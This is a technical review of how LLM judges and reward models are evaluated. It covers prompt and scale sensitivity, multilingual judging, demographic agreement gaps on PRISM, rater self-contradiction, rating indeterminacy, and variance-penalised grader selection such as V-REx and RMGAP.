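*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the instructions and the rating scale for ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each, and the paper compared their ratings with the average rating from 10 or 15 people. Most models did well, with average ratings off by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

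Changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. Most of the effect came from a scale running from −3 to 3, on which judges rated sentences as too toxic, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Without that scale, the average shift was 0.07 points.

The best judge also varied with the design. Across the twelve combinations of instructions and scale, six models came first on toxicity. One of them, GLM-5.3, ranked first in four combinations and ninth in two others.

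In a second task, the judges saw 600 answers to very hard questions, along with the correct answers, and marked each one right or wrong. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on how detailed the instructions were, but the kind of error did. With minimal instructions, 81.3% of errors were wrong answers marked right, compared with 52.4% with long instructions. If a judge makes 35 errors in 1,000 answers under both sets of instructions, it passes about 28 wrong answers with the minimal ones and about 18 with the long ones. The accuracy figures are probably too high, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff settled most of the correct labels by a near-unanimous vote of the judges they were testing.

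Changing the judge model affected verdicts more than changing how detailed its instructions were. On the 47 answers that most divided the judges, switching models changed 36.5% of verdicts, and switching the level of detail changed 17.5%.

### Instructions and answers in other languages

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports over a million scores from four open-weight judges, using nine styles of instruction and 27 languages. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, which a good judge should rate highly in any language. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, and the style of instruction 1.2%. A further 5.6% came from the interaction between the two, meaning that the same style raised scores with one judge and lowered them with another.

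Translating the instructions into the language of the answer is the clearest example of a prompt change that moves judges' scores in different directions. Compared with a basic prompt, it raised the average score given by Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered the average from Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, by 0.32. Aya's scores on Yoruba text fell by 2.16 points. Scores from two Qwen models fell by 0.20 and 0.10. Averaged over the four judges, scores rose by about 0.05, which alone would suggest that translation makes no difference.

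Gemma's gain deserves less weight because its scores with the basic prompt were unusually low, while its scores with other styles were in line with the other judges'. Human ratings of translations into and out of African languages are better evidence that the two models differ. Translating the instructions from English raised Gemma's correlation with those ratings from 0.406 to 0.455 but lowered Aya's from 0.326 to 0.219. A developer who chose the translated instructions by testing them on Gemma and then switched to Aya would have had a worse grader than with English instructions. Native speakers checked the translated instructions for only some of the languages, so poor translations may account for part of Aya's loss.

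It is harder to establish whether judges are less reliable in languages with little training data. In the translation task, average scores varied by 0.13 points between well-resourced languages and by 1.60 between poorly resourced ones, and language explained 32.5% of the variance. Much of that may reflect real differences in quality, because one dataset contained machine translations of varying quality. Without that dataset, language explained 3.0% of the variance.

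Mehrabi and colleagues also cite a study by Fu and Liu that found low consistency across 25 languages, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. When nearly all scores are high, it can be close to zero even though the raw scores mostly match, as Mehrabi and colleagues found in their own data.

Prompting judges to reason step by step gave the most uniform scores across languages, but it did not consistently give the best match with human ratings.

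### When the scoring is at fault

Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from how experimenters read a model's answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on the same questions in twelve wordings. These models were answering questions, not grading, but the same problem applies to graders.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual scoring method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Scored this way, Gemma 2's score ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording of the prompt. When a judge read the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 points to half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92. In mathematics, where the automatic scoring already recognised equivalent expressions,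 the rankings were stable with either method.

Some sensitivity to wording remained. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the twelve wordings changed whether the answer was correct. The judge also had the correct answer to refer to, which isn't possible when it has to choose the better of two condolence letters.

The same problem could affect tests of graders. Wu and colleagues read the verdicts of their three generative graders from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", so an alteration might have shifted those probabilities without changing the verdict the grader would have written. Ties can also distort results, as they probably did in RMGAP. But a scalar reward model outputs its score directly and has no written verdict to misread. The seven scalar models lost about as much accuracy as the generative ones, so scoring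 artefacts are unlikely to explain most of the loss from rewording.

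## What happens to agreement when raters change

A standard grader's scores for the same responses do not change when new raters judge them, so the change can affect only how well the grader agrees with the raters. Measuring that effect requires knowing who gave each label, which most preference datasets do not record.

### A dataset that links ratings to people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. Each person filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model, then held several conversations on topics they chose. The opening prompt of each conversation went to up to four of 21 language models, and the participant rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded the slider's position as a number from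 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number.

The dataset holds 68,371 ratings, each with a pseudonymous identifier that links it to the rater's survey and other ratings. A researcher can compute a grader's agreement with one age group or one individual, train on some people and test on others, or look for responses that the same person rated twice. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so a control grader that prefers the longer response has only small differences in length to use.

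All the participants in PRISM spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. A bigger problem for testing graders is that participants wrote their own prompts, so people in different groups rarely judged the same responses. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some groups raised certain topics more often than other groups did, although people of many backgrounds contributed to every topic. If a grader agrees less with one group, that group may have different standards, but it may also have asked harder questions or received responses so similar in quality that choosing between them was close to arbitrary. PRISM is the best public source for these comparisons, but it doesn't separate the effect of changing raters from the effect of changing prompts and responses.

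### Gaps between demographic groups

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used PRISM to test nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They turned each participant's ratings into pairs and measured each model's agreement on those pairs. For each of nine attributes, such as age or religion, they calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The table summarises their results across the nine models.

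| Attribute | Average gap (points) | Range of gaps | Models with a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 |
| Employment status | 3.7 | 1.3–5.3 | 8 |
| Marital status | 3.6 | 2.0–7.3 | 7 |
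| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most. They suggest that people who label preference data are concentrated in a few regions. This is plausible, but they had no records of who labelled these models' training data.

A large gap between the highest and lowest group is weak evidence by itself that a grader agrees with some groups more than others, because chance produces larger gaps when there are more groups and fewer comparisons in each. If a grader's true agreement rate were 60% for every group, and each group supplied 250 comparisons, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9.5 points with ten groups and about 5 with three. Religion divides people into many groups, some very small, so part of its 11.6-point gap is probably noise. One model's religion gap of 10.1 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.22).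 English proficiency has the second-largest average gap, but the difference is significant for only four models.

Li and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which treats comparisons as independent. But one person's four ratings on one prompt yield six pairs, which are not independent, so the p-values overstate the evidence. The differences by location and ethnicity still look real, since many of their p-values are below one in a million, but they are modest, at about 6 points. By comparison, Wu and colleagues' altered prompts and responses lowered a standard reward model's score by 9 to 21 points, although some of the alterations were adversarial.

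Training data seem to affect the gaps. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B started from the same base model but learned from different preference data. RM-Mistral-7B has a religion gap of 14.9 points and a location gap of 8.1, while Eurus-RM-7B has gaps of 9.9 and 5.1. Li and colleagues also report that larger models tend to be fairer, but they caution that model size and training data vary together. The 27-billion-parameter model has the largest religion gap, so choosing a larger model offers little protection.

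In a separate test, Li and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.02, compared with −5.47 for a woman and −5.57 for a man. GPT-4o wrote these answers and may have caricatured the group, so the scores don't directly show how the reward model would score answers from non-binary people.

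### Shrinking the gaps

Li and colleagues' repair, called FaRM, continues to train the reward model on those imitated answers. It minimises

(1 − λ) × average of (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where a₁ and a₂ are answers written for two different groups, θ holds the model's parameters, and θ₀ holds their original values. The first term pushes the two scores together and the second keeps the model close to its original state. If λ is zero, a model that gives every response the same score is a perfect solution, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

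FaRM lowered the average gap of a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but the model's average accuracy on four parts of a standard benchmark also fell, from 90.9% to 82.3%. A smaller Gemma model's gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points and its accuracy from 65.4% to 60.8%. Li and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at about 8%.

The gap shrank partly because the grader got worse, since replacing verdicts with coin tosses pulls agreement with every group towards 50%. The Llama model lost about a fifth of its accuracy above chance, and enough coin tosses to cause that loss would have cut the gap by about a fifth. The gap fell by 44%, so FaRM probably did more than add noise. Li and colleagues also report that agreement improved for groups the original model served badly. But they chose λ by performance on the test data, which makes the result look better than it should,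 and a developer would lose more than 8 points of benchmark accuracy to narrow the gap by 2.4 points.

Adding information about the user to the prompt would take far fewer resources. Elle (2025) tried this in *Reward Model Perspectives* with five to seven open reward models, depending on the test, using Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Elle paired each survey question with each of its possible answers, used the models to score the pairs, and converted the scores into a probability for each answer. Alignment with a group is 1 minus the normalised distance between those probabilities and the group's actual answers, so 1 is a perfect match.

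Without any steering, the choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. The groups in the American surveys nevertheless ranked similarly across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Rankings were very consistent by income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), but not by ethnicity (0.30) or citizenship (0.05).

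These figures measure something different from agreement on comparisons, and a grader can score high on them without favoring any answer. On a two-answer question that splits a group 60 to 40, a grader that gives both answers the same score has an alignment of 0.9. Such a grader also aligns most closely with whichever group is most evenly divided. If several of the models scored the answers almost equally, the groups would rank in a similar order for each of them, even if the models' scores didn't reflect any group's opinions.

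Elle then added a short biography of a group member, an instruction to answer as one, or a survey question that revealed the group. The effect sizes were small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064), and most models matched the target group better with none of these additions. A likely reason is that these reward models were never trained on comparisons in which the rater's identity changed the right answer, so they hadn't learned to use a description of the rater. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. Current prompted judges follow instructions far better than those models did, so the result is weak evidence about how current judges behave.

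### Differences between individuals

A group's average rating can hide large differences between raters, some of which concern only how people use the rating scale. For example, one person may give a decent answer 90 and another may give it 60, though both prefer it to the alternative.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, separated these habits from preferences. Raj trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on comparisons from 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. It matched 64.00% of the new people's preferences, about 3 points better than a model with half a billion parameters. Raj then modelled each person's ratings as

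rating = α × r + β + error,

where r is the reward model's score, β is how generous the person is, and α is how strongly their ratings respond to the score.

Estimates of α and β from one person's few ratings are noisy, so Raj pulls them towards the population average. The final estimate is ω times the person's own estimate plus (1 − ω) times the average, with

ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across people, and V is the sampling variance of the estimate for this person. If someone's ratings suggest they are 20 points more generous than average, τ² is 300 and V is 100, then ω is 0.75 and the correction is 15 points. Someone with fewer ratings would have a larger V and a smaller correction.

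This calibration reduced the typical error in predicting a rating (the root mean squared error) by 8.58%, from 25.52 to 23.33 points. Agreement on the comparisons Raj used for this test stayed at 68.34%, because with a positive α the calibration never changes which of two responses ranks higher. Those comparisons came from a wider set of participants than the 278 new ones, so the 68.34% is not comparable with the 64.00%.

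Most of the benefit came from β, the correction for generosity, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%. So much of the difference between PRISM participants' raw ratings has no bearing on which response they prefer, though it does matter to a developer who wants to predict how satisfied a particular user will be. The calibration needs at least five ratings from a person to be worthwhile, and with three it made predictions worse. Overall, it made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. Raj warns that the method could disadvantage people with unusual standards and few ratings, since it assumes they are closer to the average than they are.

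Demographic attributes barely predicted how generously people rated. Of the six that Raj tested, only gender had a statistically reliable link with generosity, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. The gaps that Li and colleagues found are compatible with this result because they concern which response people choose, not how they use the rating scale.

### The same person, twice

Even a grader that predicted a rater's preferences perfectly would sometimes disagree with that rater, because people contradict themselves. In *Position*, which argues that many annotations do not reflect stable preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for such contradictions. They found 683 pairs in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice, and the ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them (20%).

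In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, response and model were the same. The two ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. Because Ghafouri and colleagues had discarded every pair that differed by less than 15 points, these figures show how large a contradiction can be but don't measure how often one occurs.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
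|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| A failure of the rating process | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

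The categories need different remedies. A grader can learn nothing from ratings of a greeting, so Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude them or give them less weight. A neutral answer about Kanye West can seem balanced or evasive, and a rater who changes their mind about it has noticed two real features of the response.

In some of these cases, the alternatives may have changed rather than the person's opinion. PRISM participants usually saw a response next to others, and a plain greeting may deserve 100 beside three bad responses and 50 beside three better ones. The whole task took 70 minutes on average, so most of the repeats were probably minutes apart, which makes a real change of opinion less likely. A 40-point jump also needn't reverse a preference, since the person may have rated the alternatives higher too.

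The 20% figure is only a rough guide. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. Even if every pair below the threshold had differed by a full 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ by almost 59 on average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 35 in the identical cases.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, is better suited to comparing people because the same 100 raters judged how harmful the same prompts were. On pairs of prompts with equivalent meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request.

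Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels. But part of the link could be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent raters would favour people who rate nearly everything as harmful, and a grader chosen on the filtered labels would be stricter without being more accurate.

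Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting different people. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language-model judges also give inconsistent scores when they rate the same material again, so replacing the people with a model doesn't avoid the inconsistency either.

To separate noise from individual and group differences, a developer needs some raters to judge the same items twice and several members of each group to judge the same items. When raters contradict themselves, they limit how closely any grader can agree with them. If anything justifies a personal grader, it is stable differences between members of the same group. Only differences between group averages that remain after accounting for noise and individual differences are a reason to treat the groups separately.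 PRISM has few exact repeats and little overlap in the items people judged, so it allows only a rough version of this analysis.

### When several answers are reasonable

A rater may see two answers as equally defensible and still have to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the criteria allow more than one interpretation. For example, a sarcastic remark may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another.

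Validation normally uses forced choice, in which each rater selects one option. The developer then takes the most common choice as the correct label and counts how often a judge matches it. Raters can instead give a response set, meaning every option they consider reasonable.

Suppose 100 people judge whether a remark is toxic. Twenty think only "toxic" is a reasonable answer, 40 think only "not toxic" is, and 40 think either is. If everyone must pick one answer, and 8 of the 40 who accept either pick "toxic", the vote is 28 for "toxic" and 72 for "not toxic". The remark is then labeled "not toxic", even though 60 of the 100 people consider "toxic" a reasonable answer.

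In general, if f is the chance that someone who accepts both answers chooses "toxic", then

share who accept "toxic" = share who choose "toxic" + (1 − f) × share who accept both.

Forced choice records only which response each rater picked, so an even split doesn't show whether people firmly disagree or find both answers reasonable. Taking the majority then also discards how many raters disagreed, so a divisive remark, an ambiguous one and an obviously harmless one all end up with the same label.

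A judge could match the 100 people's judgments of the same remark exactly, but choose "toxic" nine times in ten when it accepts both answers. Asked repeatedly, it will answer "toxic" 56% of the time. Its most common answer is therefore "toxic", and the validation counts an error even though the judge differs from the people only in how it breaks ties.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, showed that this can nearly reverse the ranking of judges. In an invented example, 80 of 100 remarks have one reasonable label and 20 have two. When forced to choose one label, the raters label all 20 ambiguous remarks "toxic".

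| Judge | Correct on the 80 clear remarks | "Toxic" on the 20 ambiguous remarks | Agreement with forced-choice labels | Answers the raters consider reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Y | 74 | 10 | 84 | 94 |
| Z | 78 | 0 | 78 | 98 |

Judge X ranks first under forced choice because it breaks ties the way people do, even though it makes the most mistakes on clear remarks. It ranks last under response sets.

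Guerdan and colleagues ran experiments on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. The judges they selected with forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those they selected with response sets. The loss should be small where most items have one reasonable answer, as in arithmetic.

Their model assumes that all raters break ties in the same way. If they don't, this could affect demographic audits too. Two groups might accept the same answers, but when in doubt, one might choose "toxic" and the other "not toxic". A grader that chooses "toxic" when in doubt would then agree more with the first group, and an audit based on forced choices would report a gap in how well it serves the two groups.

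Response sets are less suitable when a grader has to pick the best of several good responses. A rater may find both of two condolence letters reasonable and still clearly prefer one, and a response set would discard that preference. Response sets lose much less information when used for content filters, which only need to separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

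## Choosing the grader whose accuracy varies least

In the company's table, grader A's agreement ranges from 60% to 90%, and grader B's from 72% to 78%. The variance criterion therefore favours B. The reasoning is that future raters and prompts will differ from the tested ones in ways nobody can list, and a grader that already does much worse in some environments than in others may do even worse in new ones. Variance here means how much a grader's agreement changes from one environment to another, not the spread of its scores for one prompt, which is often useful.

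### Training for equal error

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, as a way to train models rather than to choose between them. They call a model's average loss in an environment its risk, and they try to lower the risks and make them more equal at the same time. Their practical method, V-REx, minimises

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m) + β × variance of R₁, …, R_m,

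where m is the number of environments. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training, and a very large β makes equality almost the only goal.

The main illustration is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model has to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that reads the shapes perfectly scores 75%. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. A model that looks only at colour therefore averages 85% in training, 10 points more than the shape reader, but scores only 10% in the test. The only warning sign in training is that its scores differ between the two environments, while the shape reader scores 75% in both.

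Ordinary training had 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in the test, while V-REx scored 71.5% and 68.7%. Some results in that comparison relied on tuning with test data, which a developer facing unknown users doesn't have. When Krueger and colleagues instead chose settings by average accuracy in the training environments, V-REx's advantage on Colored MNIST vanished (52.1% against 52.0%). On three collections of ordinary images, its results ranged from 0.5 points better than ordinary training to 0.8 points worse.

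Graders can pick up cues that work like colour, such as the box around the final answer in RewardBench's mathematics items.

### Extrapolating from the tested environments

V-REx is a simpler relative of a minimax method, which the company's table can illustrate. From the panel to ordinary users, A's agreement falls 12 points on everyday prompts and 24 on specialist ones, while B's falls 4 points on each. Suppose a third group of raters differs from the panel in the same direction as ordinary users, but twice as much. Doubling the drops gives predicted agreement of 66% on everyday prompts and 36% on specialist ones for A, and 70% and 68% for B. Each prediction is twice the ordinary users' figure minus the panel's, a weighted sum with weights of 2 and −1.

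Minimax risk extrapolation finds the worst such sum when the weights add up to 1 and none is below a limit λ_min. The worst case puts the weight λ_min on every environment except the one with the highest risk, so the quantity to minimise is

(1 − mλ_min) × (highest risk) + λ_min × (sum of the risks).

If λ_min is zero, only the highest risk counts, and this becomes the worst-group criterion. A negative λ_min allows extrapolation. Writing k for −λ_min and replacing risk with agreement gives a score to maximise:

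mean − (1 + mk) × (mean − lowest).

With four environments and k = 1, the extrapolated drop below the mean is five times the observed one. B then scores 60, the length rule C 55, D 32 and A −12. A's score is impossible because the rate of agreement with raters can't be negative. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that negative weights can imply negative probabilities, so the extrapolated environment may be impossible too. Once k exceeds about 1.4, the length rule scores highest.

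In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) connect the two methods. They minimise the mean risk plus λ times the standard deviation of the risks, and prove that for any given model some value of λ reproduces the minimax result. λ is easier to interpret than β because the standard deviation is in the same units as the mean. If the n tested environments are a random sample of those the model will be used in, the penalised risk exceeds the true average risk with probability of about Φ(λ√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting λ to 1.96/√n therefore gives about 97.5% confidence.

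With the company's four environments, λ is 0.98. Subtracting 0.98 standard deviations from each mean gives 72.8 for B, 70.4 for D, 67.0 for A and 55 for C, so B scores highest. But the company used the environments for which it had labels, so they are not a random sample, and four is very few for a normal approximation.

### What equal error can reveal

Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal risks across environments can identify the causes of a label under three conditions. The model's input must contain all of those causes. The environments must differ only through changes to the input, while the process that turns causes into labels stays the same. The best possible predictor must be equally error-prone on every input.

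Under these conditions, a predictor that uses the true causes has the same risk in every environment, while one that relies on something else will do worse in some environment, because an intervention can break the link between that cue and the label. In the linear version of the proof, setting a wrong model's risks equal in two environments gives a quadratic equation for the value that the intervention assigns to an input variable. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so three different interventions on each variable are enough to rule out every wrong model. A grader whose verdicts should depend on five qualities of a response would therefore need 15 environments, and the company has four.

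The requirement that the labelling process stay fixed can roughly hold for new prompts and responses, but not for new raters with different standards. A standard grader's input also doesn't identify the rater, so it omits part of what causes the label. Equal agreement across rater groups is therefore poor evidence that a grader has found what makes a response good. The coin-toss grader, for example, agreed exactly as often with one group as with the other.

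A developer may still want equal agreement for its own sake. Krueger and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed equal risk across groups as a definition of fairness. Equal agreement is a reasonable goal, but it needs its own justification.

### From training to selection

V-REx and Risk Variance Penalization are training objectives, and they are less useful for choosing among finished graders. Training searches an enormous range of possible models, which may well include one that is both accurate and stable, while selection is limited to the candidates on the list. In the proofs, the winning predictor has the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal. Of the company's four candidates, only the length rule has exactly equal agreement, so this criterion would select it.

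Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, designed a rule specifically for selection. They argue that choosing by average accuracy in the available environments tends to bring back models that rely on cues like colour, whatever method trained them. Their rule picks the model with the highest value of

accuracy − r₀ × V,

where V measures variation in the model's internal features, not in its accuracy. To calculate V, they take all inputs with the same label and compare a feature's distribution in two environments, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They record the largest distance over all labels and pairs of environments, and then average over the features.

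They tested the rule on three image collections. For each of 12 choices of unseen environment, they trained 200 models and compared the one their rule picked with the one validation accuracy picked. In the unseen environment, their rule's pick was more accurate in nine cases, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. The average accuracy gains on the three collections were 1.66, 1.00 and 0.63 points. These gains are useful for a change that requires no retraining, but they come from image classifiers and are small compared with the differences between the graders in the company's table.

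The theory behind the rule also explains why stability alone is not enough. Ye and colleagues guarantee good performance in new environments only if features that vary little in the available environments also vary little in new ones. This was false in general for the approximately two million features they examined from one image collection. Some features that were uninformative about the label barely varied in the available environments but varied a great deal in new ones. The relationship appeared only after they set aside the uninformative features.

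Measuring a grader's features has an advantage over measuring its agreement with labels, because it might reveal instability that agreement doesn't show. For example, the length rule agrees with 55% of labels everywhere, but the typical gap in length between the preferred and rejected responses may differ a lot between everyday and specialist prompts. Measuring features requires access to the grader's internal activity, which the developer of a commercial judge usually doesn't provide.

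### The criterion in the example

A company with only agreement figures can borrow the V-REx penalty and give each grader the score

mean − β × variance.

The variances are in squared percentage points. For A, the four deviations from the mean are 12, 6, 0 and −18. Their squares add up to 504, and dividing by four gives a variance of 126.

| Grader | Mean | Variance | Score, β = 0.01 | Score, β = 0.03 | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 5 |
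|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 126 | **76.7** | 74.2 | −48 | −552 |
| D | 77 | 45 | 76.6 | **75.7** | 32 | −148 |
| B | 75 | 5 | 75.0 | 74.9 | **70** | 50 |
| C (length rule) | 55 | 0 | 55 | 55 | 55 | **55** |

A ranks first if β is below 0.012, because D's mean is only 1 point lower than A's while its variance is 81 units lower. D ranks first for β between 0.012 and 0.05, B between 0.05 and 4, and the length rule above 4.

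Those thresholds depend on the units. If the company writes agreement as 0.78 instead of 78%, every threshold becomes 100 times larger, so a β of 1 picks A instead of B. The V-REx formula also sums the risks instead of averaging them, which multiplies the thresholds by another four here. A β copied from a training paper therefore has to be converted before it can be used, and a handful of environments provides little evidence for choosing its value.

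### Stability from being useless or worse

The length rule wins at high β because its score does not depend on being right. Xie and colleagues saw something similar on Colored MNIST when they forced the risks in two training environments to be equal but let the shared risk rise. Their models relied on colour and ignored the digits' shapes, which were the stable feature. Equal risk helped to find the stable feature only when combined with pressure to keep risk low.

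A high β can also reward damage to a good grader. Suppose someone lowers B's agreement to 72% in every environment by replacing some of its verdicts with coin tosses. They would need to replace about 21% of verdicts on the panel's everyday prompts, 15% on the panel's specialist prompts and 8% on ordinary users' everyday prompts. The variance falls from 5 to 0 and the mean from 75 to 72, so the damaged version scores higher than the original whenever β is above 0.6. Yet it is less accurate in three environments and no more accurate in the fourth. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods achieve equality this way.

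Krueger and colleagues would answer that it can be right to give up accuracy where a model does best. On Colored MNIST, a model that stops using colour loses 5 points in one training environment and 15 in the other, but gains 65 in the test. That answer is correct about colour, but it doesn't justify choosing the damaged version of B. The model that switches from colour to shape gives up accuracy that came from an unreliable cue, while the coin tosses discard good and bad verdicts alike. The variance is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Testing in an environment that wasn't used for the selection can distinguish them, and so can deliberately reversing the suspected cue.

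Heavy penalties also do harm in practice. Xie and colleagues trained models on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and measured accuracy on whichever of the four kinds had the lowest, which is the one the penalty should protect. Raising λ from 1 to 100 lowered that accuracy by 1.4 to 4.8 points, depending on which kind they had left out of training.

### Hard questions look like instability

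Agreement can also vary because some environments are harder. Suppose half of a test is arithmetic and half is condolence letters. Careful raters nearly always agree on the arithmetic, where the ceiling is 98%, but often disagree on the letters, where it is 68%. A grader that reaches both ceilings has a mean of 83 and a variance of 225. A grader that gets 68% on both halves has a mean of 68 and no variance. For any β above 0.067, the criterion ranks the second grader higher, even though it misjudges 30 more sums per hundred and is no better at judging letters. A β of 0.067 is barely enough to rank B above D in the company's table.

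Krueger and colleagues warn that their method does not distinguish a model that has learned too little from data that are inherently noisy, and that it can make predictions equally bad in every environment. It performed poorly in their simulations with unequal noise. Invariant risk minimization did better in those simulations because it searches for features on which the same final classifier is best in every environment, and doesn't require the error rates to match.

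For graders, unequal noise is the normal situation, because ceilings differ between prompts and between rater groups.

### Stable and accurate graders on RMGAP

Zhou and Li's benchmark RMGAP measures accuracy and stability on the same material. They took existing public prompts on chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four responses to each that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a model then wrote a new prompt for which that response is the best fit. For example, one set of responses explains armed robbery, and its prompts include requests for a precise legal definition and for a talk to teenagers. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, so each of the 1,097 instances has 4 responses and 12 prompts.

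The study tested 24 graders: eight scalar models, two models with implicit rewards, and 14 combinations of a general language model and a scoring method. Pair accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the grader scores the suitable response above an unsuitable one. Best-of-four accuracy is the share of cases in which it ranks the suitable response first of four. Consistency is the share of cases in which it ranks the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt.

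| Grader | Pair accuracy (%) | Best-of-four accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of answering "yes, good" | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each from 1 to 10 | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
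| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each from 1 to 10 | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |
| Control: any fixed ranking that ignores the prompt | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The last row is calculated rather than measured. Each of the four responses is the right answer to one of the four prompts, so a grader that always ranks them by length orders exactly half the pairs correctly and puts the right answer first for a quarter of the prompts. Anyone selecting by consistency alone would choose this grader by a wide margin, since none of the 24 real graders exceeds about 60% on that measure.

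Ranking the five prompted judges in the table by consistency almost reverses their ranking by accuracy. Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy for the two models with implicit rewards. Their pair accuracy is only about 55%, but their consistency of 56% to 59% is about the same as that of the most accurate scalar model. This may be because their scores depend mostly on the response and little on what the prompt asks for.

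A low consistency score can also overstate how unreliable a judge is. The measure counts a swap between the third and fourth responses as a failure, even if the best response stays on top. The judges that rank all four responses also received them in a random order each time, so some of their instability may come from the order rather than the wording. Despite its 16% consistency, the Qwen judge picks the best of four responses as well as the scalar model does.

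An unstable judge may be easier to improve than a consistent one with the same accuracy. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent across prompt wordings, a majority vote over three wordings is right 78% of the time. Voting doesn't help a perfectly consistent judge, because it gives the same verdict under every wording. Real errors are only partly independent, so the actual gain would be smaller, and voting over three wordings requires three times as many judge calls.

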